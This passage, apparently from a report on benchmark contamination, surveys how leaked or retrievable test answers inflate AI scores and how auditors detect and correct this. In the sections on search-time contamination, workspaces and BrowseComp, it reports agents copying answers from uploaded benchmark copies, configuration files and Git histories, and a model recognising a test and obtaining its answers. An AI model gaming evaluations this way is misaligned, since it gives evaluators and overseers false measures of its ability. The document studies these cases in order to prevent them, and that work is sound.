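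Altered questions give a more precise estimate because each one can be compared with its original. Suppose a model gets 32 of 50 questions right in both versions, 8 only in the original and 1 only in the altered version. The scores are again 80% and 66%, but the interval for the difference is now about 3 to 25 points, because the 41 questions with the same result in both versions add almost no noise.

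In 2024 Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues turned benchmark questions into small programs that produce new numbers for every test. Zhang and colleagues say the results suggest that even leading models were substantially contaminated with MATH questions. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on these than on the originals. The team also noticed models applying the old method without checking whether it still worked.

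An altered question may be harder than the original, which could also explain a lower score. Lighthouses that flash every 14, 33 and 52 seconds flash together only every 12,012 seconds, and a model could get that wrong without having memorised the original question. A problem that needs a new method may also need a more difficult one.

The best control is to make the same changes to questions the model cannot have seen. Suppose changing the numbers in the questions lowers the score on the suspected benchmark from 80% to 66%, and on a fresh set from 68% to 63%. The change itself seems to account for about 5 points of the 14-point drop, which leaves about 9 for the leak. Lan and colleagues used this control for their zero-CoT probe, with GSM1k as the fresh set. Reading the wrong answers also helps, because a model that gives the original answer to an altered question has probably memorized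 that answer.

Changing the numbers in a question tends to understate the effect of a leak, because a model that has memorised the method can still apply it. Changing the rules tends to overstate the effect, because a solver who has never seen the original may also miss the change. Using both gives the auditor a rough range for the effect.

### Known research problems without their solutions

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) disguised whole research problems from 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem with no reference to the solution. A second model, without web access, then proposed a method and revised it in response to criticism from itself and another model. A judge model decided whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

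The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70 to 74% of the problems but matched the published method on only 17 to 19%. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence of real problem-solving, because a model reciting memorized solutions would have matched more often.

That conclusion is too strong, because most research problems have several acceptable solutions and a model can recall a standard one. For example, one published paper used an unusual idea from neuroscience to make a network's confidence more accurate, but both models the team examined proposed established statistical methods instead. Nobody implemented the proposals, so "success" means that a judge model rated them feasible and complete. With a different judge, the success rate rose from 74% to 84%. The team also acknowledges that some of the papers may have been online before the models' cut-off dates.

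The rewritten problems may also contain hints, since the model that wrote them had read the solutions. In the team's example of a successful rediscovery, the problem asked for an associative memory for hierarchical data. Two models independently proposed a Hopfield network in hyperbolic space, which was the published answer. But a Hopfield network is the textbook associative memory, and machine-learning researchers often use hyperbolic space for hierarchies, so two phrases in the question nearly gave away the answer.

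*AInstein* does not measure how much the removed terms would have raised the score, because its main results don't include a score for the original wording. An auditor could measure this by running the same solver on each problem twice, once with the paper's own terms and once without them. Adding problems from papers published after the cut-off date would show how much removing the terms lowers the score by itself.

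### Planting questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by deciding at random which questions leak. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven benchmarks into ordinary web text and trained models on it from scratch. They kept 10,000 questions out and repeated others up to 144 times. In the experiment below, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio known as Chinchilla after a 2022 DeepMind model. The table shows accuracy by number of copies. (The paper gives 32 copies in some places and 36 in others.)

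| Weights | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

In the two larger models, each of the first four copies raised accuracy by about 4 points on average. The next 140 copies added only 28 to 31 points in total, since accuracy cannot go above 100%. In preliminary experiments with a single copy, the gain was often 1 or 2 points, too small to measure reliably. These gains apply only to the leaked questions, so if a tenth of a benchmark's questions leaked, with four copies of each, the largest model's overall score would rise by only about 1.6 points.

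In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted test questions in the training data of larger models. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and trained a twin of each without the planted text. They randomly assigned each test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, and accuracy rose with fewer copies in the 8-billion-weight models than in the smaller ones.

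The gains hardly extended beyond the planted questions. WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two but have opposite answers. For example, "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", but to the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". The models did worse on the partners of planted sentences than on sentences with no planted partner. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions did no better than guessing on the originals.

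This seems to contradict the soft contamination study, where the gain on MuSR spread to questions that had not leaked. But in that study the practice came at the end of training and included worked answers from a stronger model. The paraphrase experiment also used models that could barely answer MMLU questions. Without any leak, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can't understand a question can still memorise its wording, but it gains little from seeing a paraphrase.

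### How leaked questions fade

A model can also forget leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued with new text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size, the model still did better on the planted questions. After five times that amount, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions planted 144 times. Some of it remained when the team instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, so forgetting seems to depend on new text.

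They repeated the experiment on a partly trained OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If *η* is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and *λ* the strength of the decay, the share of an old adjustment that survives *T* steps is

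(1 − *ηλ*)^*T*.

With *η* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of an earlier adjustment, but after 100,000 steps only about 5% is left. In practice the learning rate changes during training, so Bordt and colleagues multiply the factors step by step. In their experiments the models forgot even faster. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These figures are rough because early adjustments also affect later ones.

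Late leaks therefore matter more. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, so decay is slower and has less time to act. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained it. Text planted in the last quarter left stronger traces than text spread over the whole run. For an auditor, test questions in post-training data are a more serious concern than the same questions at the start of pre-training.

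### Correcting a score with planted questions

Developers could also use planted questions to correct a benchmark score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting a few test questions into the training data a known number of times and keeping others out. Developers can then measure how strongly a membership score such as Min-K% responds to a leak in their model. They fit a simple curve with two adjustable numbers to the planted questions and use it to convert any other question's membership score into *P*, the probability that the question leaked.

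The correction also needs *q*, the chance that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. Wei and colleagues estimate this from the confidence of another model, Qwen3-8B, in the right answer. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

corrected score = average of [*P* × *q* + (1 − *P*) × *y*].

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, with *P* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4. The question counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 of a correct answer. If *P* were 0.1, it would count as 0.94. A simpler version omits *q* and gives less weight to questions that probably leaked.

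The team tested both versions on the Hubble models, where the clean twin provides the true score. They drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Weighting only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
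| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works very well when questions leak heavily and at random. When only one copy of each question leaks, the correction makes the score slightly less accurate, because Min-K%++ barely distinguishes those questions from clean ones. It does far more harm when the leaked questions are easy ones that the model would have answered correctly anyway, raising the error from half a point to 11 points. Developers seldom know which of these cases applies.

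Dividing the uncorrected error by 0.3 roughly estimates the gain per leaked question. On MMLU, the gain is about 21 points for 16 copies and 44 for 64 or more. With the heaviest leaks, it is about 80 points on PopQA, a trivia test, but only 15 on WinoGrande, partly because the clean model already gets about 72% of WinoGrande right and has less room to improve.

The simpler version needs only about ten planted examples, and ordinary Wikipedia passages usually work nearly as well as test questions. But the experiments cover only exact copies. The method also counts any improvement on questions that did not leak, such as the improvement on MuSR, as real ability. Because reinforcement learning can hide the traces of a leak, a curve fitted after pre-training might be wrong for the finished model.

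### From small models to the largest ones

The gains on planted questions and the gaps on GSM1k measure different things, so the gains may look much larger. Researchers know how many copies of a planted question are in the training data, and they measure the gain on that question alone. GSM1k measures the combined effect, across a whole benchmark, of an unknown number of leaks and anything else that favours the older GSM8K questions. If half of GSM8K had leaked into a model's training data and this raised accuracy on the leaked questions by 16 points, the gap would be 8 points, the largest that Zhang and colleagues found.

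The effect on the largest models is hard to predict because larger models memorise from fewer copies, but more training text dilutes the copies and gives the model time to forget them. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 10 times the Chinchilla amount for the version with 70 billion weights and less than twice the Chinchilla amount for the version with 405 billion. The small models in these experiments forgot a great deal at more than 10 times the Chinchilla amount, but at twice that amount, 12 copies still raised the accuracy of Bordt and colleagues' smallest model by 18 points. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish the figures needed for this calculation.

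The experiments also omit much of how leading models are trained and tested. Bordt and colleagues' models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and they picked the answer to which they assigned the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. A stronger model can gain less from leaked easy questions, because it would get most of them right anyway, but it may learn more from a paraphrase or a worked solution.

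The most direct way to measure how much leaked questions raise a score is to plant questions in a large model's real training run. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, have inserted marked texts to study what it memorises, and Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk reported in 2026 that such insertions can be made without noticeably harming a model. If a company published its list of planted questions after training, outsiders could measure the effect of each extra copy, provided they could also obtain the model's token probabilities.

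## Answers found while the test is running

A model whose training data is free of test answers can still find them during a test if it can search the web or open files. Researchers call a system that uses such tools over many steps an agent. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use the term solution contamination for cases where an agent reaches information that improperly reveals the solution. Writing the questions after the model's training cut-off date does not prevent this, because a search engine can return pages posted after that date.

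The web is the most obvious source of answers. Another is the workspace, the set of files the agent receives with the task. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a solution accidentally included in a configuration file. Records of earlier runs can also reveal answers, because they contain the questions and other agents' attempts.

### Copies of the test on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to study the problem, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They gave three search agents from the company Perplexity the questions from GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2,500 expert questions on over a hundred subjects). They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of the pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. Access to the official HLE and GPQA files there is restricted, but other users had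 uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the canary string.

The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1.0 to 1.2% of SimpleQA and 1.9 to 4.2% of GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own result with the answer in an uploaded copy of HLE, then submitted the uploaded answer.

On HLE, one agent scored over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, and another scored about 20 points higher. The flagged questions could have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, a drop of that size would lower the overall HLE score by half a point at most.

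The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the check looked only at web addresses. It flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it missed copies on every other site. Han and colleagues therefore also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but stayed well above those without search. Some of the excluded pages may have helped legitimately, and the date filter relied on information that many pages lack. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, consider such filters inadequate for testing forecasts and recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen, dated copy of the web.

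### Finding an answer and gaining from it

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three cases: the search results list a page connected with the benchmark, the agent opens a page containing the question, or the agent opens a page containing both the question and the answer. A judge model identified the last case. Their main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The last two columns of the table give the share of provisional answers that were correct just before and just after the agent retrieved the answer.

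| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| HLE (medical) | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The jump is partly artificial, because the agent counted as wrong until it proposed an answer. Still, the agent usually adopted the answer it found. Search results that only listed a benchmark page had no consistent effect. The agent did better on questions with such results in four benchmarks and worse in two, so checking web addresses alone is a poor way to measure inflation.

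Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on the HLE questions. That figure seems to be the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions for which no benchmark page turned up (20.8%), but those questions may have been harder. The agent retrieved the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, and those three are worth 2 percentage points of the score. On MedMCQA, leaving out the questions whose answers the agent retrieved lowers its score from 87% to about 85%.

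A high leak rate can have almost no effect on the score if the model is already strong. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search added only 2 points. The 99% is still not a reliable measure of reasoning, because nobody can tell from it which answers the agent worked out itself.

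### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions measure how well an agent can find obscure facts online, so testers cannot simply switch off the web. After improving its check for leaks, Anthropic corrected two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores in a 6 March update to the model's *System Card* (2026).

The higher score came from a set-up in which one agent delegates the research to others. The new check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The model got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the new check found three cases that the original had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

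The system card calls all these cases "unintended solutions", without sorting them by type of leak, and links to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model sometimes recognised the test and obtained the test's answers.

Both scores fell by three questions, but the correction methods are not equivalent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the first score would have dropped to 85.9%. Running the questions again is fairer, because the model could evidently solve most of them without the leak. But it works only if the new blocklist covers every page that leaks answers. The three failures may not mean much, since a model that is right 87% of the time would get one or two of 11 questions wrong by chance.

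For HLE, Anthropic blocked known sources in advance and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript. People then reviewed the transcripts it flagged and marked answers with confirmed leaks as wrong. In February, an improved check also found three more cases on HLE, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The published counts are therefore best read as minimums.

### Fixes left in the version history

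Leaks from the workspace can be much larger. Programmers usually keep a project in Git, a program that stores every past version. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks start from the code as it was before a fix, so if the workspace still contains the later history, it also contains the official fix.

This happened with SWE-bench Pro, which had looked much cleaner than SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's audit of memorised answers. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark's public workspaces contained later fixes. Removing these fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58% and lowered other models' scores by less.

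*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same fault in SWE-bench-Multilingual, where the cleaning code covered only Python projects. After a proper clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Two points is only six tasks and could easily be chance, but chance alone would probably have raised at least one of the eight scores.

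*Claw-SWE-Bench* removes all history after the starting version, but an earlier change can also contain the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched a project's full history and found an old repair that matched the required one almost line for line. The benchmark used there normally prevents this by deleting the history and leaving a single version. This is safe but unrealistic, since a programmer at the time could also have consulted the old repair. *SWE-Time* (2026) instead keeps the history up to a cut-off date chosen for each task, because its tasks are about using that history. The same choice arises with the library of documents in a rediscovery test, where keeping the earlier work is clearly right because the system has to build on it.

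### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. It can run to thousands of steps, so evaluators increasingly have a language model flag passages for them to check. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that labels the stages of a long run and links each label to the original passage.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives advice on such reviews, based on a search through the centre's old transcripts. It recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too much, for example every use of the internet, and narrowing its instructions as evaluators check the results. It also recommends showing the reviewer the intended solution, so that it can recognise an unintended one, and combining the verdicts of several models. Hamin and Edelman report that solution contamination produced successful answers in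 at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so.

A simpler method is to search the retrieved text for the reference solution. *Agent2World* (2025) looked for shared ten-word sequences and found none in 50 tasks from two benchmarks. Like the same search on training data, this method misses reworded solutions.

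Outsiders can't do any of this without the transcripts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 automated research systems, of which 83% had published code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Publishing transcripts has already helped with SWE-bench, where users checked old logs to see how much the version history had affected the leaderboard. But Han and colleagues warn that published logs also put questions and answers online, where later agents can find them. CAISI's compromise is to share transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks and keep the rest private.

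### Blocking sources and setting rules

CAISI now runs its programming tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites, because looking up documentation is a normal part of the work. It also recommends removing leftover files and version histories from the workspace.

Some programming tasks link to pages that explain the fault, and agents cannot read them if web access is blocked. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocks access anyway and also forbids agents to inspect the version history. Where the software cannot enforce the ban, the evaluators search the transcript afterwards and count any successful run that broke it as a failure.

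Limiting an agent to an approved list of sites does not prevent leaks if those sites contain the answers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the commercial agent Valyu had a leak rate of 0% on MedQA, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed.

CAISI also found problems in its own instructions to models. It had never told them not to look up solutions to Cybench challenges. On another test it had forbidden "any additional information" about a software fault, although it considered reading the program's source code reasonable. It now advises evaluators to state exactly the rules they intend to enforce, and then to enforce them. It also wants benchmark creators to specify whether agents may use the internet. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet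 access and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running it without.

International guidance is less specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping questions or answers private, but leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. One of these is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary US recommendations for evaluators. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026.

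### Supplying a wrong answer on purpose

A transcript can prove that an agent saw the answer, but the agent might have solved the problem anyway. Blocking the source does not fully settle whether the agent needed it, because blocking also changes what else the agent finds. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans more directly, by giving the signal on purpose to see whether he could get any answer he chose.

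*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, July 2026) introduced AcquaBench, which applies the same idea to agents. Each agent answers the same question under three conditions. In CLEAN, it has only the permitted information. In GOLD, it can also find a source that states the correct answer. In SHAM, that source contains an incorrect answer of the same type and about the same length.

One question is who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In CLEAN, the agent named the wrong people. In GOLD, it found a source naming Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly. In SHAM, it found a source with an incorrect name and gave that name. These three results are an example of the first pattern in the table.

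| CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Repeats the false answer | The agent copied the source |
| Right | Right | Right | The agent did not depend on the source |
| Right | Right | Repeats the false answer | The agent could solve it but trusted the source more |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The agent did not find the source or could not use it |

A single question can fit a pattern by chance, so Luo and Peng compared averages. They used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They presented the sources in four ways, including as search results and as messages from another agent.

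| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

If an extra source had helped only by prompting the models to think harder, SHAM would have raised scores too, but it lowered every score by 7 to 8 points. The last column therefore combines the benefit of a correct answer with the harm of a false one. To estimate how much a leak inflates the score, an auditor should compare GOLD with CLEAN, which gives 11 to 18 points here.

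The weaker models gained more, as the inflation formula predicts. In CLEAN, the larger Qwen model scored 5 points higher than the smaller one, but in GOLD it scored 0.6 points lower. The reversal could be chance, but the leak hid a real difference between the models.

Luo and Peng tested small, older models on a single set of questions, and their method of planting answers favoured questions with short answers. They planted every source themselves, so their results don't measure how often agents find answers in practice. A stronger model might recognise and reject a false planted answer but still copy a true one that it could not have worked out. It would then score the same in SHAM as in CLEAN, and only the gain in GOLD would reveal the copying.

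Luo and Peng also tested an automatic detector that looks for one source containing both the question and the agent's answer. For each source it calculates

score = share of the question's words in the source × share of the answer's words in the source,

and keeps the highest result. When one source stated the answer, the detector separated copied answers from honest ones very well, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97.

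Luo and Peng then split the information between two sources. For a question about who a film is dedicated to, one source gave a code instead of a name, and the other identified the code as Sam Phillips. On 36 such questions, the detector's AUC fell to 0.38 for Llama and 0.14 for the larger Qwen model, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This failure is unsurprising because Luo and Peng had chosen sources that would score low. But the models still combined the information, and scored 12 and 15 points higher with the correct version than with the false one. A reviewer who searches a transcript for a single page containing the answer would miss this kind of leak.

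## Private test sets and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Keeping test questions secret should prevent most leaks, because nobody can train on them and no search engine can find them. The best test of this is ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark that Chollet published in 2019 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Its organisers have kept part of every version secret and have written openly about where secrecy failed.

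### The puzzles

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and a test grid. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to the test grid. Two attempts are allowed. Models receive the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour. This is part of a public puzzle, as it appears in NVIDIA's training dataset *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*:

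| | First grid (rows) | Second grid (rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2 9 2 / 4 4 4 / 9 9 9 | 0 0 0 / 5 5 5 / 5 5 5 |
| Test | 4 4 4 / 3 2 3 / 8 8 8 | ? |

A row that repeats one number becomes a row of 5s, and any other row becomes a row of 0s, so the answer is 5 5 5 / 0 0 0 / 5 5 5. The demonstration pair alone also fits the rule that the top row always becomes 0s, which is why puzzles have more than one demonstration.

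People wrote all the puzzles, and each has its own rule. Solving them takes no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects and simple counting. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025. At least two members of the public solved each of its test puzzles.

### Public, semi-private and private

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, publishes some puzzles for practice, so any recent model may have trained on them. ARC-AGI-2 also has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each.

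ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so it has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data and leaves web search off because a model's queries could put the puzzles online. It still acknowledges that the set may leak slowly.

Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which decides an annual competition. Information about the hidden puzzles can still leak through scores. A score out of 120 can carry up to log₂ 121, or about 6.9, bits of information about them, and a team can use its scores to choose between versions of its program, as Hla did with GPT-1900. In 2025, when 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, the organisers limited this leakage by using the semi-private set for scores during the competition and the private set for the final ranking.

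ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts an outside team's result only if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. That is very strict, because a system that can solve half of all such puzzles will get scores more than 3 points apart on two random sets of 120 about two times in three. The company Poetiq noticed that many models did much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) suggests contamination as the likely cause. But a gap can also reflect a difference in difficulty. ARC Prize says the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, are easier than the semi-private ones.

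### Training on lookalikes

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a private set can also fail without leaking. A developer has a model generate and solve more puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised on something similar to almost anything the hidden set could contain. The practice puzzles need not be close copies of the test puzzles, because they don't have to share their solutions.

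An invented example shows how quickly practice can cover a style of puzzle. Suppose every rule combines ideas from a list of 60, such as "reflect" or "fill the hole". If each rule combines two ideas, there are 1,770 possible combinations, and 103,000 random puzzles would include each one about 58 times on average. If each rule combines four ideas, there are 487,635 combinations, and 103,000 puzzles would cover only about a fifth of them. With 2.3 million puzzles, each four-idea combination would appear almost five times on average.

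Both puzzle counts come from real projects. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, published 103,000 synthetic puzzles, and the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another team's program that generated more than 2.3 million. NVARC's members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, work at NVIDIA and used a model with only 4 billion weights. It solved 24.03% of the private puzzles for about $0.20 per puzzle, while the runner-up solved 16.53%.

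Besides using synthetic puzzles, NVARC improved test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering, so we can't tell from the score alone how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. The 24% score also suggests that practice on this scale, with a small model, falls well short of covering ARC-AGI-2. Larger companies can afford to train on a much larger scale. NVIDIA's dataset, which supplied the puzzle above, is designed for reinforcement learning on ARC puzzles.

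Training the model on similar puzzles did not breach the secrecy of the test set, and the model solved puzzles it had never seen. But its developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect, so the result does not meet Chollet's standard, which requires the tasks to be new to the developers too.

### An audit of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a very small model with 27 million weights that solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. They credited its brain-inspired design, which has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. In August, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported a test on hidden puzzles and a series of ablations.

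The model solved 32% of 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-1 if the model had only overfitted to the public puzzles. With 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones, the 95% interval for the 9-point drop from the public score runs from about −1 to 19 points, so chance could explain the whole drop.

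The ablations, on public puzzles, gave a less flattering picture of the design.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard language-model design) of the same size | Within about 5 points of the original |
| Run the modules for more or fewer steps | Lower |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
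| Allow eight passes instead of one | Doubled |
| Always make 16 passes, instead of letting the model decide when to stop | Within a few points |
| Train only on the demonstrations of the test puzzles | Fell from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |
| Make only 30 altered versions | Within 4% of the best |

The altered versions of the puzzles are rotations, reflections and colour swaps. Most of the benefit from revising answers came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than one trained without revision.

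The original model trained on the demonstrations of the 400 test puzzles and on 560 other puzzles. It never saw the test answers, so ARC Prize does not consider this a leak. In the most revealing ablation, the 560 other puzzles were removed from the training data, and the model kept three-quarters of its score. It had therefore mostly learned each test puzzle's rule from that puzzle's own demonstrations, and carried over little from one puzzle to another. ARC Prize did not have time to train a separate model on each puzzle, which would have removed any remaining carry-over, but guessed that the score would be about 21%.

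To answer a puzzle, the model receives only a test grid and the puzzle's identification code, without the demonstrations. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle that was not in its training data. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested how a smaller, related model depends on the code and found that its accuracy fell to zero when the code was blank or random. Majority voting over 1,000 samples accounted for 10.75 points of that model's normal score.

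The hidden puzzles showed that the result was largely genuine, but they could not show why the model succeeded. A reader who saw only the semi-private score might have credited the brain-inspired design.

### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues reported indirect evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned the ARC format well. They gave the model puzzles as plain grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are their colours in ARC.

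This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who knew ARC's ten colours, but not their numbers, would guess both correctly once in 90 tries. The standard colour codes for computer terminals would have given yellow and cyan. The model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material and recognised the format from the grids alone.

The colour code is public, so a model's knowledge of it does not mean that any secret puzzle had leaked. The code does not help a model solve a puzzle whose rule is about rows, but it matters as evidence because a model that has picked it up has probably also seen many puzzles and solutions. Chollet and colleagues believe that training on public data now helps models with the hidden puzzles, but they could not measure how much, or tell whether developers had trained on it deliberately.

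An auditor could test the effect of familiarity by replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols, which leaves most rules intact. A lower score could also mean that the new version is harder. Even if the score did not change, the model might still have learned the common rules from similar puzzles.

### New games without instructions

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that private puzzles now need to differ in kind from all the public ones. The third version of the benchmark, released in March 2026, replaces the earlier grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

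The designers tried to remove anything a model could recognise. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". The only name they published for each game was a four-character code, because a descriptive name could give away the goal. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also had programs press buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

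The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who have never seen the game. Trying everything therefore lowers the score, while time spent thinking doesn't affect it.

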